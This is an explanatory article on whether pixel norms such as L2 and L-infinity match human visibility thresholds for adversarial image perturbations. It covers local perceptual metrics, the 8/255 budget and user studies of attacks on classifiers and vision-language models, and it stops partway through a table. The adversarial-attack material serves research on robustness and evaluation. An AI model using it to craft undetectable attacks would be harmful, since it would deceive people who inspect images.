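# Do image distances treat all directions alike, and are small adversarial perturbations invisible?

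## What it means for an image distance to be the same in every direction

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input, most often a photograph, that makes a classifier give the wrong answer. Christian Szegedy and colleagues first described the effect in image classifiers in 2013. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) later showed that the photograph classifier Inception v3 could be made to err by changing only the lowest-order bit of each pixel, a change no viewer can see.

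Few papers on such attacks test whether people can see the change, though. Most compute its size from the pixel values, using a formula called a pixel norm, and call the change imperceptible if the result is small. In *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?*, Sen, Zhu and colleagues (2019) surveyed 32 papers and found that 27, each with over 100 citations, used pixel norms. About half of the 27 did so because other papers had, about a fifth assumed without evidence that the norms match human perception, and the rest gave no reason.

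To conclude that a perturbation is invisible because its norm is small, we must assume that people start to notice a change at the same distance from the original image, whatever the change looks like. *Perception-in-the-Loop Adversarial Examples* (2019) points out that both attacks and defences depend on the norm matching human perception in this way.

### Images, directions and norms

A digital image is a list of numbers. A colour photograph of 299 by 299 pixels has a red, a green and a blue value at each pixel, so its list has d = 268,203 entries, each between 0 and 255 (many papers divide by 255, so the entries run from 0 to 1). The list is a point in a space of d dimensions. An altered version of the photograph is another point, and the perturbation, written δ, is the arrow from the original to the altered version.

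Sen and colleagues describe a change to an image x₀ by a perturbation direction v and a strength a. The altered image is x₀ + a·v, rounded and clipped to legal pixel values. The direction v sets the pattern of the change, such as a faint speckle over the whole picture, a slight tint, or a single pixel turning red, and raising a makes that pattern stronger.

The general formula for a pixel norm is Lp(δ) = (Σ|δᵢ|^p)^(1/p). Four versions turn up in the literature on attacks:

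- L0 is the number of entries that changed at all. Carlini and Wagner count whole pixels here and Sen and colleagues count single colour values, so one recoloured pixel can score 1 or 3.
- L1 is the sum of the absolute changes.
- L2 is ordinary straight-line length, the square root of the sum of squared changes.
- L-infinity is the largest change to any one entry. It puts a ceiling on each pixel and no limit on how many pixels change.

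An attack's norm budget, written epsilon, is the largest norm its perturbation may have. For photographs, the usual budget is 8/255 in L-infinity.

These norms can give very different sizes for the same perturbation. Göpfert, Göpfert and Hammer (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness Curves*, give the inequalities that relate them: L∞ ≤ L2 ≤ L1 ≤ √d · L2 ≤ d · L∞. For the photograph above, √d is about 518. Changing one colour value by one step gives a perturbation with a norm of 1 under all three measures. Changing every colour value by one step leaves the L∞ norm at 1 but raises the L2 norm to about 518 and the L1 norm to 268,203.

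None of the norms depends on where the changed entries are. Randomly shuffling the entries of δ leaves every norm unchanged, even if it turns a soft shadow into grain.

### The visibility threshold

If we change an image in one direction and raise the strength of the change from zero, nobody notices it at first. The strength at which an observer detects the change a set fraction of the time is the visibility threshold for that image and direction. Psychologists also call this threshold the just-noticeable difference.

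The rate is a convention, because detection improves gradually as strength increases. In one common procedure, used in *Spatio-temporal low-level neural networks account for visual masking*, the observer sees two presentations in a row and picks the one that contains the target. Zhang, Seemiller and Geisler (2023), in *Phase-dependent asymmetry of pattern masking in natural images*, asked observers whether the target was present or absent and set the threshold at d′ = 1. d′ measures detectability, corrected for an observer's bias towards yes or no, and a value of 1 corresponds to about 69% correct answers for an observer with no bias. Sen and colleagues had people increase the strength with the arrow keys until the picture just looked different. These procedures give different thresholds for the same observer, so thresholds in different directions are comparable only if they are measured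 with the same procedure.

### Two properties that conflict

People who call a distance isotropic, the same in all directions, can mean either of two things.

A distance is *isotropic in pixel space* if it grows by the same amount for every perturbation of the same L2 length. L2 has this property by definition, but the other norms do not. For example, among perturbations with an L2 length of 1 in the photograph above, the L-infinity norm ranges from 1/518 to 1. In *Image Statistics Predict the Sensitivity of Perceptual Quality Metrics*, Hepburn, Laparra and colleagues (2023) divide a perceptual distance by the L2 distance and call the result the sensitivity for that image and direction. This ratio makes isotropy easy to check, because if a distance is isotropic in pixel space, the ratio is the same for all perturbations of a given length.

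A distance is *constant at threshold* if it has the same value wherever people first notice a change. Sen and colleagues use this as their test of a good distance D. For any two just-noticeable versions x₁ and x₂ of an original x₀, D(x₁, x₀) should equal D(x₂, x₀). The condition number, the largest value of D at threshold divided by the smallest, measures how badly a distance fails this test. It is 1 for a perfect distance, and the measured values for the common pixel norms are well above 1. This property depends on what people see, so it can't be established from a formula alone.

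Suppose people notice one pattern at an L2 length of t₁ and another only at a greater length t₂. A distance that is isotropic in pixel space depends only on length, so it is larger at t₂ than at t₁ and is not constant at threshold. A distance that is constant at threshold must reach the same value at t₁ for the first pattern and at t₂ for the second. It therefore grows faster per unit of length in the direction of the first pattern, so it is not isotropic in pixel space. A distance can have both properties only if the threshold length is the same in every direction.

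The claim that small perturbations are invisible depends on the distance at which a change becomes visible being the same in every direction. L2 distance treats all directions in pixel space alike, but this helps only if human thresholds lie on a sphere around the image. For L-infinity, the thresholds would have to lie on a cube, and for L1, on a many-dimensional diamond.

### An example in two dimensions

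Imagine an image with two pixels, and a viewer who is ten times as sensitive to the first pixel as to the second. A local metric describes such a viewer. It is a matrix M, one for each image, that gives the squared perceptual size of any small perturbation as D² = δᵀMδ. Let M be diag(100, 1), the matrix with 100 and 1 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Then

D² = 100δ₁² + δ₂².

Suppose the viewer notices a change when D reaches 1. A change to the first pixel alone is then noticeable at δ₁ = 0.1, and a change to the second alone at δ₂ = 1. If both pixels change by the same amount s, then 101s² = 1 and s is about 0.0995.

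| Direction | L2 at threshold | L-infinity at threshold | D at threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| First pixel only | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 |
| Both pixels equally | 0.141 | 0.0995 | 1 |
| Second pixel only | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The L2 distance at threshold varies tenfold, L-infinity does very slightly worse, and the metric's own distance does not vary at all. So the condition numbers are 10, about 10.05 and 1. (Textbooks on linear algebra also speak of the condition number of the matrix M itself, which here is 100. Thresholds are lengths, so the square root of that figure is the relevant one.)

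The just-noticeable changes form an ellipse, and no L2 budget matches it. With a budget of 0.1, every allowed change is invisible, but the disc of allowed changes covers only a tenth of the ellipse, so the budget excludes nine tenths of the invisible changes. With a budget of 1, the disc covers the whole ellipse, but nine tenths of the disc lies outside it, including changes to the first pixel at ten times threshold. Sen and colleagues point out that an attacker who sets the budget too high wastes effort on changes that a human inspector will catch, and that a defender who relies on the budget may wrongly assume that a change with a large norm can never get past the inspector.

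For a real image, M also has off-diagonal entries, which link pairs of pixels. Brightening two neighbours together, for example, may be easier to see than brightening one and darkening the other. The ellipse becomes an ellipsoid in d dimensions. Its axes point along the eigenvectors of M, the directions that M stretches without turning, and the threshold along each axis is 1/√λ, where λ is the stretch factor. *Visual stream connectivity predicts assessments of image quality* (2020) observes that L2 is the special case in which M is the identity matrix, and models perception as a structured departure from this case.

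### Where a local metric comes from

Martinez-Garcia, Cyriac and colleagues (2017), in *Derivatives and Inverse of Cascaded Linear+Nonlinear Neural Models*, derive the matrix from a model of the visual system. Let S be a function that turns an image into a list of neural responses. Assume that a viewer tells two images apart by the difference between their responses, and define the perceptual distance as the ordinary Euclidean distance between S(x) and S(x₀). For a small perturbation the response changes almost linearly:

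S(x₀ + δ) ≈ S(x₀) + Jδ.

Here J is the Jacobian, a table of how much each response changes per unit of change in each pixel. The squared distance is the squared length of Jδ, which is δᵀJᵀJδ, so M = JᵀJ. In the two-pixel example, a visual system that multiplies the first pixel by 10 and leaves the second unchanged has J = diag(10, 1), so M = diag(100, 1). In models where neural noise limits vision, the Fisher information matrix has the same role as M.

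*On the relation between statistical learning and perceptual distances* (2021) takes the same approach and traces its starting assumption, Euclidean distance between inner responses, to psychophysical work of 1974. The ellipsoid is a further approximation. Martinez-Garcia and colleagues note that the exact region of unnoticeable changes need not be convex, and that the algebra gets more complicated if responses combine by a rule other than summed squares.

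### One image, and then all the others

A change of coordinates turns the ellipse in the example into a circle. With u₁ = 10δ₁ and u₂ = δ₂, the formula becomes D² = u₁² + u₂². Similarly, multiplying δ by the square root of M turns the ellipsoid around any one image into a sphere. Calling a distance "isotropic" therefore means little unless the coordinates are specified, because a perceptual distance that depends on direction in pixel coordinates can be the same in every direction in other coordinates.

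The same rescaling fails for another image if the viewer's sensitivities differ there. Suppose a second image has the local metric diag(1, 100), with the sensitive and insensitive pixels swapped. Its thresholds are 1 and 0.1 in the original pixels, but 10 and 0.1 in the rescaled coordinates, so they now differ by a factor of 100 instead of 10. No single rescaling equalizes the thresholds for both images, so the metric has to vary from image to image.

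Göpfert and colleagues argue that no norm can generate human perceptual distance, because a perturbation's norm is the same whatever image it is added to, while a person's ability to detect it depends on the image. Giving each image its own limit on perturbation size partly answers this objection. The hypothesis Sen and colleagues test already allows this, since the radius of the invisible ball can differ between photographs. A separate radius helps if all thresholds rise and fall together, but not if the ellipsoid turns or changes shape.

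Colour scientists have long used a metric that varies from point to point. In *Modelling, Measuring and Compensating Color Weak Vision* (2015), experimenters move a test colour away from a reference colour in several directions, record where the observer first sees a difference, and use the results to construct a matrix G(x) for the reference colour. The distance between two colours that are far apart is then the length of the shortest path between them, measured with the local matrix at each point along the path. A colour has three coordinates, so each matrix has only six independent entries. The matrix for the 299-pixel photograph alone has about 36 billion. Hepburn and colleagues say that measuring human sensitivity at many images and in many directions is not feasible, so they study computed perceptual distances as a stand-in.

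### Why human thresholds differ by direction

This matters because people are more sensitive to some changes in an image than to others, and vision scientists have measured several of the reasons.

The eye responds differently to coarse and fine patterns. Researchers measure a pattern's fineness, or **spatial frequency**, in cycles per degree, the number of light-dark repeats in one degree of the visual field. The contrast sensitivity function gives the lowest contrast a person can see at each frequency, which is the threshold "between the visible and invisible" (*Modeling neural contrast sensitivity functions in human visual cortex*). Ashraf, Mantiuk and colleagues (2024) fitted one such function to measurements from 18 studies in *castleCSF*. For patterns of light and dark, sensitivity is highest at intermediate frequencies and lower at coarser and finer ones. For patterns of pure colour,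 it is roughly level at low frequencies and falls as the pattern gets finer, so a broad tint is much easier to see than coloured grain.

Pixel norms do not measure any of this. On the screen that Zhang and colleagues used, with 120 pixels per degree, a pattern that alternates at every pixel has 60 cycles per degree, far beyond the finest gratings in the 18 studies (32). Stripes 15 pixels wide have 4 cycles per degree, which people see well. The two patterns can have identical L0, L1, L2 and L-infinity norms. The frequencies also change with the viewer's distance from the screen, so even for one image and one viewer, the thresholds do not depend on the pixels alone.

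A pattern is harder to see against a similar background, an effect called masking. Zhang and colleagues report that, in their laboratory's earlier experiments with natural photographs, the detection threshold was proportional to the product of the background's luminance, its contrast, and the similarity between its mix of spatial frequencies and the pattern's. Noise that is obvious in a clear sky can be invisible in foliage. Moving a perturbation from the sky to the foliage changes its direction in pixel space but leaves every pixel norm the same.

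In their 2023 experiment, three observers looked for a small striped patch in natural backgrounds, and the threshold fell steadily as the patch's light and dark bars lined up better with those of the background. Zhang and colleagues cite a similar result by Rideaux and colleagues, who added targets to contours in photographs. People detected a target most easily if it was in phase with the contour, and least easily if it was in opposite phase. Switching to opposite phase flips the sign of the perturbation. A local metric cannot express this difference, because δᵀMδ is the same for δ and −δ, so an ellipsoid centred on the image gives both the same threshold. The ellipsoid is a better approximation than the sphere, but it is still an approximation.

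**Brightness adaptation.** In bright light the eye follows Weber's law, so the smallest visible step in luminance is a fixed fraction of the background luminance. According to Ashraf and colleagues, contrast sensitivity in dim light rises with the square root of the illumination, and sensitivity to static light-dark patterns starts to fall again above about 1,000 candelas per square metre, which is brighter than ordinary indoor screens. The same step in luminance is therefore easier to see in a dark region than in a light one. Pixel values partly correct for this because screens convert them to luminance along a curve with smaller steps at the dark end, but this correction doesn't change with the viewer's adaptation, which varies between images.

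A larger patch of a faint pattern is easier to see than a smaller one. *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) uses this in a footnote to argue against the L-infinity norm, which gives the same size to a change of epsilon in the top-left pixel and a change of epsilon across the whole image, even though the two plainly do not look equally large.

L2 does better here for small patches. In the formula that Ashraf and colleagues use, sensitivity to a small patch grows with the square root of its area, so the contrast at threshold falls by the same factor. The L2 norm is contrast times the square root of area, so it stays about constant at threshold. Beyond a critical area, which is smaller for finer patterns, sensitivity levels off. Larger patches then need nearly the same contrast, so their L2 norm at threshold keeps rising with area.

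People's sensitivity also differs by direction when experimenters vary the statistics of a texture instead of single pixels. *Efficient coding of natural scene statistics predicts discrimination thresholds for grayscale textures* starts from the hypothesis that people are most sensitive to the statistics that vary most from one natural image patch to another, and uses it to predict thresholds along many directions in a space of textures.

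### Three things a viewer might be doing

"People cannot see the perturbation" can refer to quite different tasks, and the threshold depends on which one is meant.

The strictest task is to compare the changed image with the original. Participants in the study by Sen and colleagues saw the clean photograph, watched it change, and could return to the clean version whenever they liked. A change that people can't see under these conditions can properly be called imperceptible.

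A content moderator or security guard has a harder job because they see only the altered image. Sen and colleagues list this as a limitation of their design. Zhang and colleagues chose their yes-or-no task for a similar reason, since people typically can't compare the same scene with and without the target under natural conditions. Their observers saw each background for a quarter of a second and had to decide whether the patch was there. They still had an advantage over a real inspector because they knew what the patch looked like and that it would be in the centre. Removing the original probably raises some thresholds by a larger factor than others. For example, a slight brightening of a whole photograph is obvious next to the original but looks like a different exposure on its own, while a few red dots on a panda's face look wrong with or without the original.

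A viewer may see heavy noise all over a picture and still be sure that it shows a cat. An earlier study by Mahmood Sharif and colleagues tested norms by asking whether people still put low-resolution thumbnails in the right category. Sen and colleagues object that people notice changes in a normal-sized image well before they change their minds about what it shows. In *Contrast affects stimulus detection in natural scenes*, Lopes, Tavares and Mendonça (2025) found a similar gap in video, where viewers needed less contrast to detect that something had briefly appeared than to perceive its shape correctly. So if the standard is whether a person would have given the right label, a classifier that mislabels a plainly visible attack has still made an error.

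## The 8/255 pixel bound and how visible it is

The usual L-infinity bound of 8/255 lets an attacker raise or lower every colour value in an image by up to 8 steps on a 0-to-255 scale, about 3% of the full range. The researchers who made this bound standard did not test whether people can see such changes. Two user studies from 2025 and 2026 tested this, and participants detected changes of this size about a quarter of the time in one and more than four fifths of the time in the other.

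### Where the number came from

The first argument for an L-infinity limit was based on the precision of digital images. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy argued that an 8-bit file stores each colour value in steps of 1/255 and loses anything finer, so a classifier should not change its answer over differences smaller than a step. In their best-known example, where a perturbation made a classifier mistake a panda for a gibbon, epsilon was 0.007, which they equated with the smallest bit of the file. This reasoning supports a limit of about one step but not eight, because an 8-bit file can record a change of eight steps.

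Eight became the usual limit through work on CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 photographs of 32 by 32 pixels. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), Madry and colleagues trained classifiers on these photographs to withstand any change that moved each colour value by at most 8 steps. They needed a precisely defined set of changes to train and test against, and did not test whether people could see them. RobustBench, a public leaderboard for defended classifiers that started in 2020, adopted the same limit for CIFAR-10. This gave later authors a practical reason to keep it, because results at different limits are hard to compare.

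Researchers have since applied the 8/255 bound to much larger images. In *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, Redgrave and Czajka (2025) train classifiers at 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and on bird photographs of 224 by 224 pixels, and describe 8/255 as the typical bound for tests.

The same limit need not be equally visible at both sizes. People usually look at CIFAR-10 thumbnails enlarged, and enlargement makes a pattern coarser without changing its norm. On Zhang and colleagues' screen, a pattern that alternates at every pixel has a frequency of 60 cycles per degree, which is too fine to see. Enlarging the thumbnail eightfold, to 256 screen pixels across, lowers the frequency to 7.5 cycles per degree, which people see well.

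### How large a change the budget allows

A limit on the L-infinity norm only loosely constrains the other norms, and the inequalities between the norms show how loosely. To derive them, take a perturbation δ with an L2 length of 1 in an image with d colour values, so that Σδᵢ² = 1. Let m be the size of its largest entry, which is its L-infinity norm.

No single square can exceed the total, so m² ≤ 1. Each of the d squares is also at most m², so 1 = Σδᵢ² ≤ d·m². Together these give

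1/√d ≤ L∞ ≤ 1.

The norm is 1 when a single entry carries the whole change, and 1/√d when every entry changes by the same amount.

For L1, square the sum of absolute values. The result contains all the squares, which add up to 1, plus cross terms that cannot be negative, so L1 is at least 1. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, applied to the absolute values and a list of d ones, gives the upper limit:

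1 ≤ L1 ≤ √d.

Among changes with the same L2 norm, a change to a single entry has the largest L-infinity norm and the smallest L1 norm. The reverse is true of a change that alters every entry by the same amount.

If the L-infinity norm is fixed at ε, instead of the L2 norm at 1, rescaling the first inequality gives an L2 norm between ε and ε√d. The L1 norm lies between ε and εd. A 224 by 224 colour image has d = 150,528, and a CIFAR-10 image has d = 3,072. For ε = 8/255, or about 0.0314, the ranges are as follows.

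| | 224 by 224 photograph | CIFAR-10 thumbnail |
|---|---|---|
| √d | 388 | 55.4 |
| L2, one channel of one pixel changed | 0.031 | 0.031 |
| L2, every channel at the limit | 12.2 | 1.74 |
| L1, one channel of one pixel changed | 0.031 | 0.031 |
| L1, every channel at the limit | 4,722 | 96.4 |
| PSNR, one channel of one pixel changed | 82 dB | 65 dB |
| PSNR, every channel at the limit | 30 dB | 30 dB |

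PSNR, the peak signal-to-noise ratio, is an engineering measure of image fidelity, with higher values meaning smaller errors. For pixel values between 0 and 1, it equals 10·log₁₀(1/MSE), where MSE is the average squared change, or L2²/d. If every channel changes by the full 8/255, the MSE is (8/255)², about 0.00098, and the PSNR is 30.07 dB for an image of any size. PSNR depends only on the L2 length and d, so it gives no more information about the pattern of the changes than L2 does.

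Two perturbations of a photograph can both reach the 8/255 limit while one is 388 times as long as the other. For a thumbnail, that factor is only about 55, so the limit specifies a perturbation's length less precisely for a large image than for a small one.

The allowed perturbations form a cube, and at each corner every channel has moved by the full 8 steps, up or down. For a 224×224 colour photograph, the cube has 2^150,528 corners, all the same size under every Lp norm. One corner brightens the whole picture, and another brightens the left half and darkens the right. Nearly all the others look like coloured static.

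Noise drawn uniformly at random from the cube has a smaller L2 length than a corner. Each coordinate is uniform between −ε and ε, so its average square is ε²/3 and the L2 length of the noise is close to ε√(d/3), which is 7.0 for the photograph.

Unlike the 8/255 bound, an L2 bound limits the overall size of a perturbation but can allow a large change to a single pixel. RobustBench uses an L2 bound of 0.5 for CIFAR-10, which allows an attacker to change every channel of every pixel by about 2.3 steps out of 255, or one channel of one pixel by half its range.

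### Equal L1 size, different structure

Attacks that limit only the L1 norm tend to make a few large changes. In *How Much Do ℓ₁ Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026) added a cap on how far any single colour value may move, so the attack has to spread the same total change over more colour values.

To compare the attacks fairly, they measured the total (L1) size of the perturbation whenever a capped attack fooled the classifier, then ran the uncapped attack on the same image with that size as its budget. The results below are medians for one of the attacks, on 1,000 photographs from ImageNet (a large labelled collection) and 5,000 thumbnails from CIFAR-10.

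| | Largest change, uncapped | Largest change, capped | Effective support, uncapped | Effective support, capped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 0.457 (117 steps) | 0.016 (4 steps) | 215 | 1,770 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.306 (78 steps) | 0.063 (16 steps) | 37 | 90 |

Effective support is L1²/L2². If a perturbation changes k entries by equal amounts, its effective support is k. The measure ranges from 1 to d because its square root, L1/L2, lies between 1 and √d by the inequality above.

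At equal L1, the L2 length is therefore inversely proportional to the square root of the effective support. The ImageNet medians imply that the uncapped perturbation is about 2.9 times as long as the capped one by L2. It is 29 times as large by L-infinity and equal by L1. The uncapped attack also fooled the classifier on 97% of the photographs where the capped attack had succeeded.

Shirian and colleagues measured two learned image distances, LPIPS and DISTS, but did not test which version people find easier to see. LPIPS compares the activations of a trained neural network on the two images, and DISTS is similar. With the cap at 4/255, the median LPIPS distance for the same attack on ImageNet fell by about 68% and the DISTS distance by about 62%. These figures come from a separate comparison in which the two versions shared a nominal budget but could differ in their actual L1 size, so they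 don't isolate the effect of structure. Shirian and colleagues also say that lower LPIPS or DISTS distances do not show that people cannot see a change.

Small patches become visible at a roughly constant L2 norm. This rule suggests that the capped version is less visible, because it has the smaller L2 norm at equal L1 norm. But the changes in an L1 attack are scattered over the picture, and the rule for a single patch may not apply to them.

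Capping the change to each pixel value barely lowers an attack's success rate, at least against ordinary classifiers. In all 18 combinations of attack, classifier and image collection, a cap of 32/255 or tighter kept at least 95% of the original success rate. Results varied more for classifiers with adversarial training (training on attacked images). Against two that had trained on L-infinity attacks, one of the L1 attacks had to make large changes to single values to keep its success rate. The structure of the perturbation, and possibly its visibility, therefore depends on the classifier as well as the budget.

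### What people detect from 1/255 to 8/255

Redgrave and Czajka asked 330 people on the online platform Prolific to judge whether bird photographs of 224 by 224 pixels had been perturbed. Each participant first saw a clean example and one perturbed at 8/255, then another clean example and one at 1/255, as a warning that some changes are hard to spot. They then judged 50 images, which were 10 photographs in five versions each: clean, and attacked at 1/255, 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255. This gave 3,300 judgements at each strength.

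Participants almost always missed the faintest changes. They noticed most changes at 4/255 and above, and over 80% at 8/255. Redgrave and Czajka conclude that examples at 8/255 may be too easy to notice to count as truly successful attacks.

The strength of the 80% figure as evidence depends on the false-alarm rate, the share of clean images that people wrongly called perturbed. Four fifths of the images in this test were perturbed, and a participant who always answered "perturbed" would have caught all of those at 8/255. The paper plots the false-alarm rate in a chart but doesn't state it in the text. It was probably low, because a clean image should look no more altered than one perturbed at 1/255, and people rarely flagged those.

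The measure d′ corrects for this bias. It equals z(detection rate) − z(false-alarm rate), where z converts a proportion into the matching point on a standard normal curve. If participants wrongly flagged 20% of the clean images, a detection rate of 80% gives a d′ of about 1.7. If they wrongly flagged 10%, the same detection rate gives about 2.1. In both cases, the average attacked bird image at 8/255 was well above the visibility threshold of d′ = 1.

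Participants had an easier task than an unprepared viewer would. They knew that some images were perturbed and had seen what to look for. They also saw the same photograph in five versions, so they could compare a speckled bird with a cleaner view of it. Many bird photographs have plain sky or blurred leaves in the background, where there is little detail to mask noise. Pixel size and viewing distance must also have varied, since people on Prolific use their own screens. These factors affect how high the detection rates are more than how steeply they rise with epsilon.

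An attacker who wants to stay invisible can defeat an undefended classifier at 1/255. In the same paper, a standard network (ResNet50) without adversarial training correctly identified 73.7% of the birds in clean images and 0.15% at 1/255. A ResNet50 with conventional adversarial training identified 34.6% in clean images, 27.8% at 1/255 and 4.6% at 8/255. The larger bound makes much difference only against the defended network. Redgrave and Czajka argue from this that faint attacks are more dangerous wherever human operators look at the same images, because an operator will usually notice the cause of a failure at 8/255.

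### Four attacks under one limit

*Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents M-Attack-V2, an attack on models that answer questions about images, and reports two user studies of how visible the attack is.

In one study, participants labelled 50 images as perturbed or clean. Half were clean, and half had been perturbed with M-Attack-V2 at a bound of either 8/255 or 16/255. The results are averages over 10 user groups of unstated size.

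| | Attacked images flagged | Clean images wrongly flagged | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 27.4% | 6.9% | 0.88 |
| 16/255 | 42% | 2% | 1.85 |

Zhao and colleagues point out that 58% of the attacked images at 16/255 passed inspection even though participants were looking for perturbations. That figure is accurate, but it reflects the participants' caution as much as their eyesight, because they hardly ever called an image perturbed unless they were sure. The d′ column, calculated from the paper's percentages, accounts for this caution. An equally sensitive viewer with no bias toward either answer would be right about 82% of the time at 16/255 and 67% at 8/255. By the d′ = 1 standard, M-Attack-V2 is slightly below the visibility threshold at 8/255 and well above it at 16/255.

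(A d′ worked out from group averages is approximate. Pooling people who differ in caution tends to make it too low, and an average also hides the difference between pictures where the noise is obvious and pictures where nobody could find it.)

Participants also wrongly flagged more clean images in the 8/255 test than in the 16/255 test, although the clean images had no perturbation in either. They were probably guessing more because the real perturbations were fainter. Raw detection rates at different budgets are therefore not quite comparable, even within one study.

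The 27.4% here and the figure of over 80% for the birds were measured at the same L-infinity budget, but some of the gap may come from a difference in L2 length. Zhao and colleagues list the sizes of their perturbations, evidently as averages per colour value, since none exceeds the L-infinity limit. At 8/255, the average L2 size for M-Attack-V2 (the root of the mean squared change) is 0.025. No attack could exceed 0.0314, so the perturbations on the birds were at most about 25% larger by this measure. In the study of M-Attack-V2, doubling the budget roughly doubled d′. At that rate, a 25% increase in length would raise d′ from 0.88 to about 1.1, still well short of 1.7. The rest of the gap must come from the patterns, the photographs, the repeated views or how the two groups of participants used the word "perturbed", and we can't tell from these studies how much each contributed.

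The second study bears more directly on whether L-infinity treats all directions alike, because it compared four attacks at the same limit, 16/255. Ten participants each looked at 40 images, 10 from each attack. They were told, falsely, that exactly half the images were perturbed, and had to select the 20 that looked most perturbed. The size columns below are again averages per colour value, taken from the paper's main results, and the largest possible value is 0.063.

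| Attack | L1 size | L2 size | Images selected as perturbed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AnyAttack | 0.054 | 0.057 | 84% |
| SSA-CWA | 0.059 | 0.060 | 54% |
| M-Attack-V2 | 0.038 | 0.044 | 32% |
| M-Attack | 0.030 | 0.036 | 30% |

The percentages in the last column show relative visibility, not detection rates, because each participant had to choose 20 of the 40 images. A participant would have picked 20 whether they saw noise in all 40 images or in none, so the four figures always average 50%. The 32% for M-Attack-V2 shows only that it was harder to see than AnyAttack and SSA-CWA. In the other study, which had no quota, participants flagged 42% of M-Attack-V2's images at the same budget.

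The ranking of the attacks is still informative. L-infinity is the same for all four, yet participants chose AnyAttack's images almost three times as often as M-Attack's. L2 matches their choices somewhat better, because the two attacks with large L2 sizes were also the two that participants chose most. But L2 ranks SSA-CWA slightly above AnyAttack, and L1 also ranks it higher, while participants chose AnyAttack far more often. M-Attack-V2 is also over 20% larger than M-Attack by L2, yet participants chose the two about equally often. With 10 participants and 100 judgements per attack, small differences mean little, but the gap between AnyAttack's 84% and SSA-CWA's 54% is wide compared with the spread of 4 to 8 points that the paper reports for those two figures.

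Zhao and colleagues fixed the strength and compared the patterns, so their design cannot provide a condition number. That requires finding the strength at which each pattern becomes visible, as Sen and colleagues did for a set of hand-made directions.

Their paper also reflects the ingrained habit of treating a perturbation's norm as a measure of its visibility. It opens by describing adversarial perturbations as imperceptible to humans, and its main table lists L1 and L2 sizes under the heading "Imperceptibility". Judging by those sizes, SSA-CWA should have been the easiest attack to spot. In the limitations section, they acknowledge that they control imperceptibility through the L-infinity budget and check it only with a small human study.

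### Using the budget without claiming invisibility

Other recent papers use the same budget without claiming that the perturbation is invisible. In *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer*, Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2026) change a model's confidence in its answer without changing the answer. They work at 8/255, which they call the standard L-infinity budget, and describe the perturbation as small, with "no claim of invisibility". They say a viewer can see it on close inspection in a minority of images.

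They compared each attacked image with its original using LPIPS and SSIM. SSIM is an older score that measures similarity in local brightness, contrast and pattern, and identical images score 1. They also used two harmless operations for comparison.

| Change to the image | LPIPS (lower is closer) | SSIM (higher is closer) |
|---|---|---|
| Attack at 8/255, average | 0.067 | 0.892 |
| JPEG compression at quality 95 | 0.006 | 0.967 |
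| Cropping by two pixels and resizing | 0.074 | 0.696 |

Whether the attack counts as minor depends on the metric. It is about as large as the crop and eleven times as large as the compression by LPIPS, but much smaller than the crop by SSIM. The comparison involved no human viewers, and a crop that nobody would notice can score badly just because it shifts every edge slightly.

LPIPS distances also vary widely between images with nearly the same L-infinity norm. In each of the twelve combinations of model and question set, the average norm of the altered images was between 0.0298 and 0.0308, just under the limit. The LPIPS distance averaged 0.067 overall but reached 0.385 for one image. If LPIPS tracks visibility even roughly, some of these images look far more altered than others with about the same pixel norm.

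*RAID* (Eddoubi, Ricker and colleagues, 2025) reports similar figures for a much larger set of 216,000 attacked images, built to test programs that detect AI-generated pictures. The average LPIPS distance from the clean image is 0.09 at 8/255, 0.24 at 16/255 and 0.40 at 32/255, while SSIM falls from 0.85 to 0.63 and then 0.47. Doubling the bound from 8/255 multiplies the average LPIPS distance by about 2.7, and doubling it again, by about 1.7. At 8/255 the standard deviation of the LPIPS distance is 0.07, nearly as large as the average.

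Eddoubi and colleagues write that an L-infinity bound alone does not show how much a perturbation distorts an image, and that a low LPIPS value does not show that the perturbation is below a visibility threshold. They decline to call their perturbations imperceptible at any of the three budgets, and say that those at 16/255 and 32/255 change the image's structure in clearly measurable ways. Their abstract, however, gives "imperceptible perturbations" as an example of how malicious actors might evade a detector.

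## Just-noticeable changes measured along ten directions

In 2019, Sen and colleagues measured visibility thresholds along ten directions around each of three photographs to test whether any pixel norm is constant at threshold. *Popular Imperceptibility Measures in Visual Adversarial Attacks are Far from Human Perception* (Sen, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) added condition numbers for the same experiment.

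The study's finding that no pixel norm is constant at the threshold of visibility is solid. Its condition numbers, which reach 163 for L2, are less reliable, because the largest ones depend on changes to a single colour value, and half the participants never saw those changes.

### The hypothesis

The hypothesis is that there is some p, the same for every photograph, for which each photograph has a threshold r. People would see a change to the photograph only if the change's Lp norm is at least r. Because viewers disagree about what they see, Sen and colleagues state the hypothesis for an ideal observer with the median perception of the population.

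Since p can be any number from 0 to infinity, they could not test every norm separately. Instead they designed patterns that change s colour values by the same amount a. A value below 128 goes up by a and any other value goes down by a, so no value leaves the legal range as long as a is at most 128. The norm of such a change is

‖δ‖p = (s·a^p)^(1/p) = a·s^(1/p).

Two patterns that change the same number of values have the same factor s^(1/p) for every p, so under the hypothesis they must become visible at the same strength a. If they do not, the hypothesis is false for every pixel norm. The formula also implies that, for any finite p, a pattern that changes more values must become visible at a lower strength.

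### Ten directions and an arrow key

The photographs showed a panda, a macaw and a cat, all familiar from earlier papers on attacks, and were resized to 299 by 299 pixels to fit the classifier Inception v3. Eight of the directions were hand-made patterns of the kind just described. The other two came from standard attacks on Inception v3: the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which moves every value one step up or down according to the sign of the classifier's gradient, and projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes many smaller steps.

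| Direction | Values changed | Pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Centre value | 1 | Red value of the centre pixel |
| Random value | 1 | Red value of one random pixel |
| Red dots | 288 | Red values of 288 random pixels |
| Full-colour dots | 288 | All three values of 96 random pixels |
| Red eyes | 288 | Red values around the animal's eyes |
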